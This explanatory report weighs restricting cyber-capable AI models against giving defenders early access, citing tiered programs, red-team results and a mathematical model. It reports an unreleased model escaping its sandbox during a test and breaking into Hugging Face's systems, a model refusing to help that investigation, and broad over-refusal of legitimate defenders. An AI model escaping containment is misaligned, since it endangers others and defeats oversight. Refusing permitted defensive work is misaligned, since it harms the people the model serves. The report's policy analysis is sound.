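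At launch, the public could use Astra for defensive tasks such as secure code review, but not to create exploits. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, trusted Daybreak users would eventually be allowed to do more. Fortune (2026) reported before the release that only a handful of partners would receive the most advanced functions.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
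|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Monitoring, incident response, malware analysis |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations only | Penetration testing, simulated attacks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Finding vulnerabilities, code review, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organizations | Exploit validation, advanced vulnerability research |

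An independent researcher can therefore get help with malware from Anthropic but can't get access to its penetration testing tier. Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain data, and OpenAI requires individual members to use hardware security keys. These are reasonable precautions, but each one excludes some legitimate defenders. Organizations with no security staff may never apply.

### The case against restriction

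A security team that runs into a refusal loses time, while an attacker who uses an unrestricted model does not. In *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) gives an example from July. During a test with its guardrails removed, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response.

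Hugging Face could switch because hosting such models is its business. Most organizations would have had to do the work by hand during an attack. Bianco also says that the stronger frontier models have come with tighter restrictions, while open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Defenders who use frontier models therefore accept more refusals for a smaller advantage. Bianco wants defenders to measure how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

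Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders have run into high refusal rates across frontier models.

Security researcher Joshua Saxe makes a broader argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy … makes us way less safe* (2026), starting from the advantages defenders already have. They far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. They also have more to gain from AI. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into almost any organization without it, so it adds less to what they can do, whereas defenders are losing and have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly.

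Saxe estimates that the open-weight models available to attackers are only a few months behind closed ones. Attackers can retrain these models for attack and run them without monitoring. Saxe expects them to avoid closed models, whose developers monitor and block attackers. On this view, restricting closed models mostly takes tools away from defenders. Saxe recommends making closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models.

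A test by the data company Scale AI supports the claim that attackers have alternatives. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes testing six models with 1,849 human-written prompts asking for help with misuse. An AI judge counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. In September the leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and two stayed below 1%.

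The open-weight model had about 810 violations, against fewer than 19 for each of the two best closed models. An attacker who meets a refusal can easily try another model. But the safeguards on the best closed models clearly have an effect, and a specific answer from a weaker model may still be less useful than one from Mythos would be. Each prompt was a single message, so the test didn't measure whether a model could carry out an attack over many steps. It also didn't measure how often the safest models refused legitimate requests, which Oathout and colleagues also count as a failure and test for separately.

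Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models, but there is at least one important exception. In a campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool against about thirty organizations. Anthropic detected the campaign, which is an argument for the monitoring Saxe wants, but monitoring didn't deter the group from trying.

Bianco's objection is hardest to answer for an organization that hasn't prepared. A verified account might have avoided the refusal, but the organization has to get one before the emergency. The case also shows that open-weight models help defenders, because a policy that removed them would have left Hugging Face with less help.

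### Whom a restriction delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this dispute into a mathematical model. It divides the people affected into three groups:

- sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, who can steal a model, build one or find a foreign equivalent;
- opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get;
- defenders spread across many organizations.

Suppose that sophisticated attackers get an adequate substitute for a restricted model at a steady rate of *λ*_S a year, and defenders at a rate of *λ*_D. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is then

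e^(−*λt*),

with that group's own rate in place of *λ*. Restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders whenever *λ*_S is larger than *λ*_D.

Commey's illustrative annual rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months for a substitute. After one year, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack one. An immediate public release would therefore newly equip a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But it would also equip nearly all the opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have no substitute.

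Saxe's argument is mainly about the first group, and restrictions are most effective against the second. The model can't show which group matters more, because that depends on how much harm each does with the same tool. Commey also includes the wider benefits of open models, such as privacy and competition, and the drawback that a model can't be recalled after it is published.

The paper compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

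| Policy | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then public release | 31.3% |
| Permanently controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on which values Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range of values and in 32.3% with a wider range.

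The results depended heavily on the assumptions. Controlled access won 2.5% of the time when opportunistic misuse was lowest and 38.2% when misuse was highest. It won 25.3% of the time when sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% when they were fastest. It also did much worse when the benefits of open access were larger. Someone who expects many amateur attackers and someone who worries mainly about foreign intelligence services could therefore accept the same model and reach opposite conclusions about controlling access.

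Saxe prefers giving nearly everyone monitored access to a closed model, which is not one of the four policies but lies between controlled access and open weights. The developer could still cut off an abuser, but many more abusers would get access.

### Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

The value of a head start also depends on whether AI favors defense or offense once everyone has it. If it favors defense, a short delay may be enough to get through a difficult transition, but if it favors offense, the delay postpones a lasting problem.

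Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, argued in 2026 that AI helps detection more than deception. An intruder usually has to stay hidden until they reach something valuable, and a single odd login can reveal the intrusion. Machine learning is good at finding such oddities in large sets of records, and the defender owns the records. The intruder has to behave normally in a network they know much less about than the defender does.

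The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained in 2025 why attackers may gain instead. One reason, as Bengio and colleagues point out, is that attackers can use a tool that sometimes fails. If AI makes each attempt almost free, even a low success rate can produce many break-ins. Reviews of the question, including work from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), find no single answer, because AI's effects vary across the stages of attack and defense.

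These views lead to different predictions:

| View | What should happen as AI spreads |
|---|---|
| AI helps detection more | Defenders discover intruders sooner, and fewer intrusions cause serious damage |
| AI helps attackers more | More attempts succeed, including attempts by people with little skill |
| The effect varies | Well-monitored organizations become safer while poorly monitored ones lose ground |

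The best evidence would be the share of attempts that cause damage and the time an intruder stays undetected, broken down by the target's size and resources. A count of reported incidents would not be enough, because it could rise either because attackers succeed more often or because better detection reveals intrusions that would once have gone unnoticed.

Current model tests provide little evidence about Maschmeyer's argument. In the UK institute's simulated networks, nobody responded to the alerts the models set off, so a noisy attack could succeed as easily as a quiet one. A better test would give both sides the same model, put defenders in charge of a monitored network, and measure how often they stop an intruder in time.

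A developer whose access program has more suitable applicants than places could also admit some of them at random and compare their losses with those of applicants who have to wait. This would avoid a serious problem with comparing Glasswing partners to everyone else, which is that the partners were mostly large and well defended to start with.

As of July 1, Saxe saw no sign of a crisis. By Saxe's account, threat reports from the large AI companies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describe attackers using AI mostly to do familiar things faster, such as reconnaissance and phishing. Weeks later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. No criminal was behind that attack, so it doesn't contradict Saxe's observation about criminals. But it does show that models had more offensive skill than attackers were visibly using, so criminal attacks may become more serious.

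### Why a head start expires

Attackers can catch up by waiting for a rival developer or an open-weight project to release a similar model, stealing the model, buying access through a third party, or training a copy on the model's answers. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts at such copying and uses classifiers to detect them. Having more routes shortens the expected wait. If an attacker has three independent routes, each with a constant chance of success over time and an average wait of three years, the first success comes after one year on average.

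Developers can also end defenders' head start themselves by releasing a model publicly. Fable 5 became public about two months after the limited release of Mythos Preview. Fable's safeguards were meant to keep the dangerous capabilities restricted, but after its release, defenders' advantage depended on classifiers as well as on a list of approved users.

A head start protects people only if defenders finish their work before it ends. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this. If the head start lasts *τ* years, defenders deploy protection at a rate *μ*, and sophisticated attackers find a substitute at the rate *λ*_S, the chance that a defender finishes in time is

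*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*_S) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*_S)*τ*)).

The first part is the chance that the defender beats the attacker when there is no deadline. The second part lowers that chance to account for the coming public release. The table uses Commey's figures for the attackers' rate and for the faster defenders, who need about five months on average. The slower defenders need two years.

| Length of head start | Faster defenders finish in time | Slower defenders finish in time |
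|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 32% | 7% |
| 6 months | 60% | 18% |
| 1 year | 70% | 26% |
| 2 years | 72% | 33% |

Extending the head start beyond a year adds little for the faster defenders, because by then the attackers have often found a substitute. The results are worse if open-weight models really are only a few months behind. If attackers take four months on average to catch up, even an unlimited head start would protect the faster defenders only 45% of the time and the slower ones 14%.

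Speeding up the defenders can therefore do more than lengthening the restriction. In the table, cutting the slower group's average from two years to five months raises its chance from 18% to 60% with a six-month head start. Quadrupling the head start to two years instead raises it only to 33%. Engineers, money for testing and simpler ways to install updates would all help, and would remain useful after attackers caught up.

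A developer can renew the advantage by giving vetted defenders each new model first, as long as it stays ahead and nobody steals its models. But repeated short head starts don't replace a long one for defenders who are slow to update their systems. A hospital that can restart its systems only once a year gains little from getting each new model two months early.
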